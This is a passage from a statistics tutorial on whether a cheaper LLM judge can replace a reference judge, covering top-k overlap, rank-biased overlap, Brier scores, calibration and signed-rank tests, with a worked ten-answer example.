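Meng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models*, report both measures for the same rankings. They ranked image-recognition models, rather than answers, by accuracy on a small sample of images and compared this with the ranking on all 10,000 test images. With their best method and 180 images, the Spearman correlation for 27 models was 0.904 and the J for the top ten was 0.656, or about eight shared models. For 28 models on an easier task, the correlation was 0.788 and the J was 0.481, or between six and seven shared models.

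Rank correlation and top-ten overlap can disagree widely. One of the methods the paper compared with its own chose the 35 images that looked most likely to cause mistakes. On the easier task, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.603 with the full ranking, but only three of the top ten models were the same, while random choice would give 3.6 on average. On another task with 25 models, the correlation was 0.051, practically zero, but five of the top ten matched.

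AI judges may also disagree most at the top ranks. In an experiment on labelling search results as relevant or not, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) attributes disagreement between sources of labels mainly to the very top ranks. This disagreement affects which search system looks best at finding the single most relevant document, but assessments of larger sets remain reliable.

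### Choosing k

The value of k changes the result, often erratically when items are few. In the example:

| k | Answers shared | J | Average J by chance | Probability of sharing at least as many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 10% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.5% |

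A researcher could say that the judges chose identical sets by reporting only k = 6, or that they barely agreed by reporting only k = 2. The 0.5% for k = 6 would be convincing if the researcher had chosen six in advance, but it means little if the researcher tried several values and picked the best.

The first row compares the top 10% of a ten-item list, which is one item, so J can only be 0 or 1. Both judges put A first, and two random rankings would agree on the first item one time in ten. A rule such as "compare the top 10%" needs a list long enough for 10% to be a reasonable number of items.

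The intended use usually determines the main value of k. If reviewers can read 50 transcripts a week, k is 50. Results for a few smaller and larger values, such as 25 and 100, show whether the conclusion depends on that exact number.

### Ties at the cut-off

Tied scores are a bigger problem for top sets than for Spearman correlation, because a tie that spans the cut-off leaves the top set undefined. Ties are also common, as Landesberg's results for GPT-5 showed.

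Suppose both judges again used only the labels "high", "medium" and "low". The reference judge would rate A, B, C and D high, and the alternative judge A, B, C and E. Each judge then has four answers for three places, and J depends on what the researcher does next:

- Taking tied answers in alphabetical order gives A, B and C for both judges, so J = 1.
- Choosing at random among the tied answers gives a J of 0.2, 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.42.
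- Keeping all the tied answers gives two sets of four that share three, so J = 0.6.

The alphabetical result is the misleading one, and it can easily happen by accident, since sorting software often leaves tied items in file order. The software then orders both judges' ties the same way, for a reason unrelated to the judges. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties by document number inflated the similarity between search engines' rankings. In the six years of search competitions they examined, 72% of the rankings contained ties.

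They also explain how to calculate the average over random choices without simulating them. Each item in a tied group that spans the cut-off counts as a fractional member of the top set, with a weight equal to the number of places left divided by the size of the group. Here each of the four answers has a weight of 3/4. Multiplying the two judges' weights for each answer and adding up the products gives the expected number of shared items. A, B and C contribute 9/16 each, for a total of 1.69 out of three, so the expected shared fraction is 0.56.

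The right rule depends on what a tie means. If the judge couldn't distinguish the tied items, averaging over random choices reflects that uncertainty. If the items really are equally good and there is room for all of them, keeping them all makes sense.

But keeping all ties can produce sets of different sizes, and J then can't reach 1. If only the alternative judge used the three labels, the four answers it rated high would include all three of the reference judge's top answers, and J would be 0.75. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of how language models select genes from experimental data, supplements J with the *overlap coefficient* for such cases. The coefficient is the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set, which is 1 in this example. A judge could also get 1 by putting every item in its top set, so the set sizes should be reported with the coefficient.

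Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by building their test items without ties at the cut-off. Exactly five of the 30 answers in each pool were entirely correct, and the sixth-best was clearly worse. Ties can't be designed out this way when the items are collected from real use.

### Near misses and real losses

J counts a near miss the same as a complete miss. The alternative judge ranked B fourth, just outside its top three, and J would have been the same if B had been last. The scores on either side of the cut-off help distinguish these cases. The alternative judge gave E a probability of 0.75 and B 0.70, so a difference of 0.05 decided which of them made the top three. The standard deviation of the differences between the two judges is about three times that, so the choice between B and E could easily have gone the other way.

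Comparing one judge's top tenth with a larger top set from the other also shows near misses. In Gardner and Neufeld's model, at a correlation of 0.50, only 32% of one judge's top tenth falls in the other's top tenth, but 65% falls in the other's top 30%. A team worried about missing serious cases could have the reference judge rescore the cheaper judge's top 30%, although at this correlation it would still miss about a third of the reference judge's top tenth.

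Some differences near the cut-off are systematic. Xu and colleagues show that a judge that favours elaborate wording will rank a wordy item above a better but plainer one whenever the difference in quality is smaller than the judge's preference. If the cut-off falls between the two, the top set is wrong, and more comparisons don't correct it. In their experiment, rankings based on the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recovered on average half of the five correct answers. A statistical correction for wordiness raised this to 82%. The correction assumes that quality and wordiness are unrelated, which was true of their artificial answers but may not be true of real ones.

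A team ultimately needs to know how much worse its results would be with the alternative judge's set. In the example, the purpose is to find answers that contain errors. At k = 3, every answer chosen by either judge contains an error, so replacing the reference judge would not make the results worse, even though J is only 0.5. At k = 4, the alternative judge does better, because all four of its choices contain errors, while the reference judge's include D, which is sound. A difference of one answer is not enough reason to prefer the alternative judge, but the example shows that a low J doesn't necessarily mean worse results.

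Even without outcomes, the shared fraction o limits how much worse one set can be than the other. The sets differ only in the items that the judges don't share, so their proportions of errors can differ by at most 1 - o, which is one third here. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) applies this worst-case reasoning to ranked search results.

The researcher can also compare the two sets using the reference judge's scores. The reference judge's average probability is 0.88 for its own top three, 0.78 for the alternative judge's top three and 0.52 for all ten answers. The alternative judge's set therefore achieves 72% of the reference set's improvement over a random choice. This measure counts any departure from the reference judge as a loss, even where the reference judge was wrong.

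### Rank-biased overlap

J is suitable when everything in the top set gets the same treatment. Sometimes people work down a list and stop when they run out of time, so the first few places matter most and no single k is right. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed *rank-biased overlap* (RBO) for comparing lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some items in common. It combines the shared fractions at every depth of the list:

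RBO = (1 - p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + ...)

Here A₁ is the shared fraction for k = 1, A₂ for k = 2, and so on. The researcher chooses p, the *persistence*, between 0 and 1. It can be read as the probability that a reader goes on from one item to the next. The reader looks at two items on average when p = 0.5, and ten when p = 0.9.

In the example, the shared fractions begin 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8. RBO is 0.81 with p = 0.5 and 0.88 with p = 0.9, but the higher figure is weaker evidence of agreement. Both judges ranked the same ten answers, so their sets must be identical by the end of the list, and a high p gives those late matches a lot of weight. Two random orders of ten items average 0.65 with p = 0.9 and 0.20 with p = 0.5. Anyone reporting RBO for judges that scored the same short list should also give this baseline.

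Both results assume that the lists continue to match beyond the tenth place. Some software stops adding at the end of the list, which gives 0.53 with p = 0.9. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of visibility in AI search, notes that this shortened version is a lower bound, since any matches further down could only raise it. With the same p, two identical lists of ten would score 0.65 rather than 1.

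### Distances between top-k lists

Sometimes k is fixed but the order within the top set also matters, as when a team publishes a top ten. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object to comparing such lists only as sets, because two top tens with the same items in opposite orders would then count as identical. They adapt measures for full rankings to lists in which some items are missing.

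One of their distances extends Kendall's tau. It adds a penalty of 1 for each pair of items, drawn from either list, whose order the lists must disagree about. An item on a list counts as ahead of any item missing from it. In the example, the top threes are A, B, C and A, C, E, which makes six pairs. B and C get a penalty because the reference judge ranks B ahead of C, while the alternative judge lists C but not B. B and E also get one because the reference judge lists only B and the alternative judge lists only E. The other four pairs are consistent, so the distance is 2 out of a possible 9.

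If two items are both on one list and both missing from the other, the lists don't show whether the judges disagree about their order. Fagin and colleagues let the researcher set the penalty for such a pair between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0 assumes the judges agree, and 1/2 is the average over all possible orders of the missing items. With a penalty of 0, two top tens with the same items in opposite orders have a distance of 45, compared with 0 for identical lists and 100 for lists with no items in common.

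Another distance, the *footrule*, places every missing item at position k + 1 and adds up the differences in position. A contributes 0, B 2, C 1 and E 1, for a total of 4 out of a possible 12. A missing first item adds more to the distance than a missing last item, but the footrule treats an item that just missed the list the same as one ranked at the bottom. Someone who has both judges' scores for every item can use the actual positions instead.

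Fagin and colleagues proved that the Kendall and footrule distances are always within a constant multiple of each other, so choosing between them matters less than using either one instead of plain overlap. They also listed every possible top ten from 20 items and measured how well each distance predicted the others. Plain overlap was the worst predictor of almost all the others. It takes only a few distinct values, so it misses finer differences between lists.

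## Are the alternative judge's probabilities as accurate as the reference's?

Spearman correlation and Jaccard overlap don't measure how accurate a judge's probabilities are. Accuracy matters when a team acts on a fixed threshold or adds up the probabilities to estimate how many of 10,000 answers are faulty.

The usual measure of this accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

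Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p - y)²

p is the judge's probability for an item, y is the item's outcome and n is the number of items. The score runs from 0, the best, to 1. A judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes are. Brier's original version adds the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score, so scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

For the ten answers in the example, the squared errors are:

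| Answer | Outcome | Reference judge | Alternative judge | Alternative minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | +0.0075 |
| B | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | +0.0800 |
| C | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | -0.0175 |
| D | 0 | 0.4900 | 0.1600 | -0.3300 |
| E | 1 | 0.1600 | 0.0625 | -0.0975 |
| F | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2500 | +0.0475 |
| G | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.0400 | -0.0825 |
| H | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4900 | -0.0725 |
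| I | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0100 | -0.0125 |
| J | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | +0.0600 |
| Average | | 0.1615 | 0.1198 | -0.042 |

The alternative judge has the better score, but most of its lead comes from D, the sound answer to which the reference judge gave 0.70. Without D, the difference shrinks from -0.042 to -0.010. If the verification had overlooked an error in D, and its outcome should have been 1, the alternative judge would be worse by 0.018. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so the outcomes of the items that contribute most to a difference are worth checking again.

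Halving all the alternative judge's probabilities would leave its ranking and top sets unchanged but raise its Brier score to 0.230, hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found that many judges score even worse. They asked eight small open models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task, and the average Brier score was 0.414. A stronger commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.232.

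### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the true probability that an item contains an error is q, and the judge states p. The squared error is (1 - p)² if there is an error and p² if there isn't, so the expected score is

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = q(1 - q) + (p - q)²

The judge has no influence on the first term. The second is the square of the judge's error, e = p - q, and is zero only when the judge states the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses the same derivation to show that small errors add little to the expected score. A probability off by 0.1 adds only 0.01, and one off by 0.2 adds 0.04.

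Some plausible measures aren't proper. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) give absolute error as an example in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*. If q is 0.7, a judge that reports 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one that reports 1 has a lower expected error of 0.30. With squared error, the judge that reports 0.7 has the lower expected error, at 0.21 compared with 0.30.

Although an answer either contains an error or doesn't, its true probability of error, q, can be understood as the share of answers with errors among all those that look like it on the available evidence. Unless the evidence settles every case, q(1 - q) is above zero for some answers, so even a judge that always reports q has a positive Brier score. If the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that score is about 0.167.

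This unavoidable part is the same for two judges who score the same items, so it cancels out of the difference between their Brier scores. Lai and colleagues show that this paired difference estimates which judge's probabilities are closer to the true ones, measured by average squared distance. A difference of 0.042 would separate a perfect judge from one whose probabilities are all off by about 0.2. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives an example from the institute's own leaderboard, where expert human forecasters scored 0.086 and the best language models 0.103 when the post appeared. Even this gap of 0.017 corresponds to errors of about 0.13 on every question.

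### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A judge can have a poor Brier score because its probabilities are too high or too low, or because it can't tell faulty answers from sound ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two. The researcher groups the items by stated probability and computes three quantities:

- *Reliability* is the average squared difference between a group's stated probability and the share of its items that contain errors. Despite the name, lower is better.
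- *Resolution* is the average squared difference between that share and the share for all items together. Higher is better, because it means that the judge's groups really differ.
- *Uncertainty* is b(1 - b), where b is the *base rate*, the share of all items that contain errors. It depends only on the items.

Both averages count each group in proportion to its size. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The ten answers can be divided at one third and two thirds:

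| Judge | Group | Answers | Average probability | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | High | A, B, C, D | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Reference | Medium | E, F, G | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Reference | Low | H, I, J | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Alternative | High | A, B, C, E | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Alternative | Medium | D, F | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Alternative | Low | G, H, I, J | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Using each group's average as the stated probability gives:

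| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0185 | 0.0417 | 0.2500 | 0.2268 |
| Alternative | 0.0571 | 0.1750 | 0.2500 | 0.1321 |

On this grouping, the reference judge is better calibrated but has the worse Brier score, because the alternative judge separates faulty answers from sound ones much more sharply. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Conversely, a judge that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers but useless for finding errors, because its resolution is zero.

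The totals are higher than the actual Brier scores because the split is exact only if all items in a group have the same probability. Grouping discards the information in the reference judge's ordering within its middle group, where it gave the faulty answer E 0.60 and the sound answer G 0.35. The groups are also so small that three faulty answers out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, so the comparison of reliability here does little more than illustrate the arithmetic.

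The Brier score also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low on average. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread between 0 and 1, and the predictions were either all 0.1 too high or randomly 0.1 too high or too low. The median Brier score was 0.176 in both cases. But the first set of predictions was too high by 0.095 on average (slightly less than 0.1, because no probability can exceed 1), and the second was right on average. A team that added up the first set of predictions over 10,000 answers would overestimate the number of faulty answers by about 950.

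### Calibration curves

Calibration needs a separate check, usually a calibration curve. The researcher sorts the probabilities into groups, as in the table above, and plots the share of each group's items with an outcome of 1 against the group's average probability. For a well-calibrated judge, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below it at the high end mean that the judge is overconfident, which *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes as a known failing of language model judges.

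*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) includes calibration curves for judges that estimated whether coding attempts would be accepted. DeepSeek's probabilities closely matched the actual acceptance rates. When Claude or Gemini gave a probability above 0.85, only 40% to 50% of the attempts were accepted. A team that used 0.85 as its cutoff would get very different results after switching from DeepSeek to Claude or Gemini.

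Calibration also depends on how the researcher obtains the probability. Landesberg compared two methods on 490 pairs of responses: asking the judge to state the probability that response A was better, and reading the probability that the model internally assigned to answering "A". In the group with the highest internal probabilities, the average probability was 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. In the group with the highest stated probabilities, the average was 0.88 and A won 76% of the time. Averaged over five groups, the calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for internal ones.

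A calibration curve should show how many items are in each group, since a group of five can be far from the diagonal by chance. With very few items, it is better to compare only each judge's average probability with the overall share of answers that contain errors. In the example, half the answers contain errors, and the average probability is 0.52 for the reference judge and 0.495 for the alternative, so neither is noticeably too harsh or too lenient overall.

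### What can serve as the outcome

A program can establish the outcomes for some tasks. For example, Afrin and Shihab checked code by running tests. For summaries, they had to rely on how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and they used a small language model to decide borderline cases. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect and treat the results for such tasks as a robustness check.

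Even random mistakes in the labels favour cautious judges. If one label in ten is wrong, a judge that could identify every true label would get its best expected score by giving probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0. Labels from reviewers who have already seen the reference judge's probabilities are worse, because those probabilities may influence the labels.

When outcomes are missing, using the reference judge's own verdicts in their place can reverse the result. In the example, this means labelling A to E as faulty, because the reference judge gave them more than 0.5, and F to J as sound. The reference judge then has the better Brier score, 0.072 against 0.100 for the alternative judge.

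Only the labels for D and H have changed, because the reference judge's verdict was wrong on those two answers. On D, the alternative judge's 0.40 was much closer to the truth than the reference judge's 0.70, but the new label penalizes it. On H, both judges were badly wrong, but the new label makes them look right. A judge that copied the reference judge's verdicts as plain ones and zeros would score a perfect 0 against these labels but 0.20 against the real outcomes, worse than either actual judge. Scores of this kind measure how well a judge imitates the reference judge. That can be useful, for example for predicting an expensive judge's verdicts cheaply, but the write-up shouldn't present it as accuracy.

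Another substitute is the mean squared difference between the two judges' probabilities, which is 0.023 in the example. It looks like a Brier score with the reference judge's probabilities in place of the outcomes, but it measures the distance between the judges. Swapping them doesn't change it, so it can't show which is more accurate. Suppose the reference judge gives 0.7 to a sound answer, whose outcome is coded as 0. Alternative judges that give it 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far from the reference judge, but their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64. The distance would equal the expected rise in the Brier score from switching to the alternative judge only if the reference judge's probabilities were exactly right, and in the example switching lowers the score.

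### Could the difference be due to chance?

*Assessing predictive accuracy* (Redelmeier, Bloch and Hickam, 1991) presents a test for two raters who give probabilities for the same cases. According to Lai and colleagues, the test extends an earlier one by Spiegelhalter for whether a single forecaster's Brier score is consistent with all the probabilities being exactly right.

For two judges, a natural null hypothesis is that each item's true probability lies halfway between their two values, so that neither is closer. With a for the alternative judge's probability and r for the reference judge's, the test statistic is

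z = Σ(a - r)(a + r - 2y) / √(Σ(a - r)²(a + r)(2 - a - r))

The numerator of z is the total difference in squared error, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, z is -0.4175/0.425, or -0.98. The two-sided p-value is about 0.33, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

Lai and colleagues prefer a confidence interval, because a test gives little information about the size of a difference. They don't have to guess each item's true probability q, because q(1 - q) is never more than 1/4. For the Brier score, the standard error of the difference is then at most √(D/n), where D is the mean squared gap between the judges' probabilities and n is the number of items. In the example this is √(0.02275/10), or 0.048, which gives a 95% interval from about -0.14 to +0.05. Comparing similar judges helps, because the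 closer their probabilities are, the less the difference can vary by chance. The interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough with ten items.

Lai and colleagues applied the method to nearly two years of rain forecasts for Queens, New York. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125. Those made two days ahead were worse by 0.021 ± 0.010, a clear difference. Forecasts made five days ahead were worse than those made four days ahead by 0.010 ± 0.011, so even with hundreds of daily forecasts, it was unclear whether that difference was real.

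For independent forecasts, *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) recommends simpler tests on the item-by-item differences, such as a *permutation test*. If the judges were interchangeable, each item's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Ten differences can have 1,024 combinations of signs, and 340 of them produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is again 0.33. The signed-rank test is similar but replaces the size of each difference with its rank, which limits the influence of an item like D.

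### Turning a score from 1 to 10 into a probability

Many judges rate items from 1 to 10. Dividing the rating by ten puts it on the right scale but doesn't make it a probability. If a judge rates how likely an answer is to contain errors, an 8 means a probability of 0.8 only if about 80% of the answers rated 8 contain errors.

With plenty of labelled items, a researcher can simply count the share of errors at each rating. With fewer, it is better to fit a curve. *Platt scaling* uses

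p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(as + b)))

where s is the rating and the researcher chooses a and b to match the labelled outcomes as well as possible. If a judge already gives probabilities, *temperature scaling* adjusts them with a single number by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a temperature. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a temperature of 1.75, which turns 0.95 into 0.84, and this was enough for nearly perfect calibration.

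The researcher has to fit the mapping on items that are not part of the comparison. Suppose both judges had answered only "high", "medium" or "low" for the ten answers, and the researcher replaced each label with the share of errors among the answers that received it. The alternative judge's "medium" would become 0, because D and F are both sound, and its Brier score would be 0.075. That is better than the 0.120 it got with its full probabilities, although three labels contain less information. The score improves because the mapping was fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. The reference judge would score 0.208, so the comparison would also greatly exaggerate the difference between the judges.

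If labelled items are scarce, the researcher can divide them into several parts and convert the ratings in each part with a mapping fitted on the other parts. More flexible mappings need more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) mapped ratings on a 1-to-5 scale onto reference ratings. With 100 labelled items, a simple linear correction matched a neural network on error per item and reproduced the spread of the ratings better. With 1,500 labelled items, the neural network was better on every measure.

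The items used for fitting also have to resemble those in the comparison. Afrin and Shihab fitted mappings on one kind of task and applied them to another. Platt scaling improved the Brier score on average but made it worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling with 16 labelled items from the new task made it worse in only 9%. For four somewhat larger judges, whose raw probabilities were better, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm more often than not.

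Both judges should get the same treatment. If a researcher recalibrates only the alternative judge, its lower Brier score may be due to the recalibration, and the reference judge might have improved as much if it had also been recalibrated.

### Scores from different datasets

A Brier score of 0.08 may not be better than one of 0.16 if the scores come from different items, because the score depends partly on how many items contain errors. An uninformative judge that gives every item the base rate scores 0.25 when half the items contain errors and 0.09 when a tenth do.

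Hoessly shows how misleading this can be with two sets of simulated medical predictions. Predictions of osteoporosis, which affected 7% of people, had a median Brier score of 0.064 even though they were 0.1 too high. Perfect predictions of smoking, which was more common at 26%, had a median of 0.168.

A *skill score* adjusts for the base rate:

skill = 1 - (Brier score / base-rate score)

Skill is 0 for a judge that always states the base rate and 1 for one that is always certain and right. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* uses it to compare forecasts of whether repeated experiments would again find a significant result. One method had a Brier score of 0.226 and a skill of 0.048 on economics experiments. Another had a better Brier score, 0.193, on philosophy experiments, but its skill was -0.007, slightly worse than stating the base rate.

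Skill scores also have weaknesses. Lai and colleagues point out that this one isn't proper, so reporting honest probabilities doesn't always give a judge the best expected score. Winkler proposed a version that adjusts each item separately, and *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare programs that predict when different language models will answer correctly.

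In the journal version of the paper on misconceptions, Hoessly (2026) advises against comparing even adjusted scores across datasets. The skill of perfect predictions depends on how the true probabilities are distributed, which researchers rarely know. If the true probability is 0.5 for every item, perfect predictions have a skill of 0. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions have a skill of about one third, although the base rate is the same.

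None of this affects a comparison of two judges on the same items, since both have the same base-rate score. In the example, the reference judge's skill is 0.35 and the alternative judge's is 0.52, so their order is the same as before.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that a test with a better Brier score can be less useful. They imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients, is fatal if missed and is easy to cure. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm for half the healthy patients. Another detects only half the cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. Doctors should prefer the first test, but its Brier score is worse (0.41 against 0.14) if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. The second test still scores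 better if each result is converted to the actual probability of disease.

Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, which accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. It is the share of all patients who are correctly treated, minus t/(1 - t) times the share who are treated unnecessarily, where the threshold t is the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A threshold of 5% means that missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. At that threshold, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the other test 0.098.

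A similar problem arises with judges that look for rare but serious faults. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.10, while a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125, so the forecast that rules the event out gets the better (lower) score. A team screening transcripts for dangerous behaviour would usually prefer a judge that said 25%, because the team would at least know which transcripts to check.

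Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions and isn't meant for any particular decision. Mathematically, it equals the average loss from acting on the probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with the losses from misses and false alarms set to match each threshold. That is a reasonable summary when a judge will have many uses or its use is still unknown. A team that already knows its threshold should also compare the judges at that threshold.

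In the ten-answer example, a team that considers a missed error three times as bad as a false alarm should review every answer with a probability of 0.25 or more. Using either judge, it would review eight answers, including all five faulty ones. The two judges are therefore equally useful to that team on these answers, even though their Brier scores differ by 0.042.

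## What does a one-sided signed-rank test on the paired results show?

In the ten-answer example, the alternative judge's Brier score is 0.042 lower than the reference judge's, but most of that lead comes from one answer, D. A researcher may also want to know whether the alternative judge tends to do better across the answers. The usual tool is the signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945 in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. It weights each difference by the rank of its size.

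### From differences to a p-value

For each answer, the researcher subtracts the reference judge's squared error from the alternative judge's. A negative difference means the alternative judge was closer to the truth. The researcher then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs:

| Answer | Difference | Rank of its size | Closer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0075 | 1 | Reference |
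| I | -0.0125 | 2 | Alternative |
| C | -0.0175 | 3 | Alternative |
| F | +0.0475 | 4 | Reference |
| J | +0.0600 | 5 | Reference |
| H | -0.0725 | 6 | Alternative |
| B | +0.0800 | 7 | Reference |
| G | -0.0825 | 8 | Alternative |
| E | -0.0975 | 9 | Alternative |
| D | -0.3300 | 10 | Alternative |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 17, and the ranks of the negative differences add up to 38. If the judges were interchangeable, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and each sum would average 27.5.

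There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely under that null hypothesis. The positive ranks sum to 17 or less in 165 of them, so the one-sided p-value for "the alternative judge is better" is 165/1024, or 0.16. For "the alternative judge is worse", the researcher counts the 883 patterns with a positive sum of 17 or more, which gives 0.86. (The two p-values add up to more than 1 because both include the 24 patterns with a sum of exactly 17.)

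The data are too weak to show that the alternative judge is better. The 0.86 also does not show that it is good enough to replace the reference judge. Showing that would require a test with a non-inferiority margin.

In any one-sided test, the researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the data. Choosing it afterwards can double the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. The software's wording can also cause mistakes. In SciPy, a Python library, "less" means that the first set of numbers tends to be lower than the second. Lower squared errors are better, so if the alternative judge's errors are entered first, the researcher has to choose "less" to test for an improvement. Choosing "greater" would give a p-value of 0.86.

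### Three uses of the same test

The meaning of the test depends on which values the researcher subtracts. Subtracting the reference judge's raw probabilities of error from the alternative judge's tests whether one judge is more lenient, meaning that it tends to give lower probabilities. In the example, the rank sums are 24 for the positive differences and 31 for the negative ones, and the p-value for "the alternative judge gives lower probabilities" is 0.38. This comparison doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show which judge is more accurate.

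A high p-value doesn't show that the judges agree. If one judge's probability were 0.5 higher than the other's on half the items and 0.5 lower on the rest, the judges would disagree badly on every item, but the test would show no difference in leniency.

Subtracting errors against outcomes, as in the table above, tests accuracy. Without outcomes, this use isn't available.

The third use tests whether a finding repeats. Suppose the reference judge's scores showed that a new prompt improved a system's answers. The researcher has the alternative judge score the old and new answers to each question, subtracts the old score from the new one, and runs the test on the differences. The reference judge's scores only determine which direction to test. If the alternative judge is equally harsh on both answers, its harshness cancels out. A low p-value means that the finding holds with the alternative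 judge too, although the two judges may disagree about many individual answers.

A write-up that reports only "a signed-rank test between the judges" leaves the reader guessing which of these it was.

### What the test says about the centre

The R documentation page *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* gives the null hypothesis that the paired differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. This holds if the two judges are interchangeable, because swapping the judges reverses the sign of every difference. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the judges are not interchangeable.

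Concluding that the differences are centred below zero requires the further assumption that they are symmetric around their centre. Without symmetry, a lopsided distribution can produce a low p-value. For example, with fifty small positive differences and fifty large negative ones, each judge is better equally often, but the positive ranks sum to only 1,275 out of 5,050 and the one-sided p-value is below 0.0001.

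This centre is the *pseudo-median*, estimated by averaging every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and taking the median of those averages. Ten differences give 55 averages, of which 17 are positive and 38 negative in the example. These counts always equal the positive and negative rank sums when there are no ties or zeros, which is why the test concerns this centre. The estimated pseudo-median is -0.0175, while the mean difference is -0.042 because D pulls the mean down.

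Course notes from the University of Minnesota explain how to get a confidence interval from the same sorted list by counting in a fixed number of places from each end. For ten items and 95% confidence, counting in nine places gives an interval from -0.135 to +0.034. This interval is more informative than the p-value of 0.16 because it shows that the data are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a modest loss.

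The pseudo-median and the mean can have opposite signs. If the verification had missed an error in D, the alternative judge's Brier score would be worse by 0.018. But the rank sums would be 27 for the positive differences and 28 for the negative ones, and the pseudo-median would still be negative, at -0.001.

With more items, the signed-rank test and the Brier score can conflict sharply. Suppose the alternative judge's squared error is about 0.01 lower on 90 of 100 items and about 0.30 higher on the other ten. Its Brier score is worse by 0.021, yet the signed-rank test strongly favours it, with rank sums of 4,095 to 955 and a p-value far below 0.001. A judge that is slightly better on routine transcripts and badly wrong on unusual ones would produce this pattern, and a safety team would be wrong to adopt it because of the test.

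### Independent items

The calculation treats the signs of the differences as separate coin tosses, so the test is valid only if the items are independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 210 studies that compared predictive models using cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The results for the parts are related because the training data overlap, yet 97% of the studies used tests that assume independence, most often the paired t-test and the signed-rank test.

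In simulations with equally good models, those two tests gave a significant result about 19% of the time at a nominal 5% significance level. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times and included all the results in the tests, the rate rose to 77%. Zeng and colleagues explain that two models almost always differ slightly on any particular dataset, and enough repetitions will make that accidental difference significant.

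Running a judge repeatedly on the same items creates the same problem. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged each of about 500 comparisons three times and never changed its verdict, so the extra runs added no information. Suppose a researcher ran both judges thirty times on the ten answers, got the same probabilities every time and entered all 300 differences. The p-value for "the alternative judge is better" would fall from 0.16 to about one in a billion. The researcher should average the runs for each item and enter one difference per item. Likewise, if several answers come from one problem, it is safer to enter one average difference per problem.

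### Other tests on the same differences

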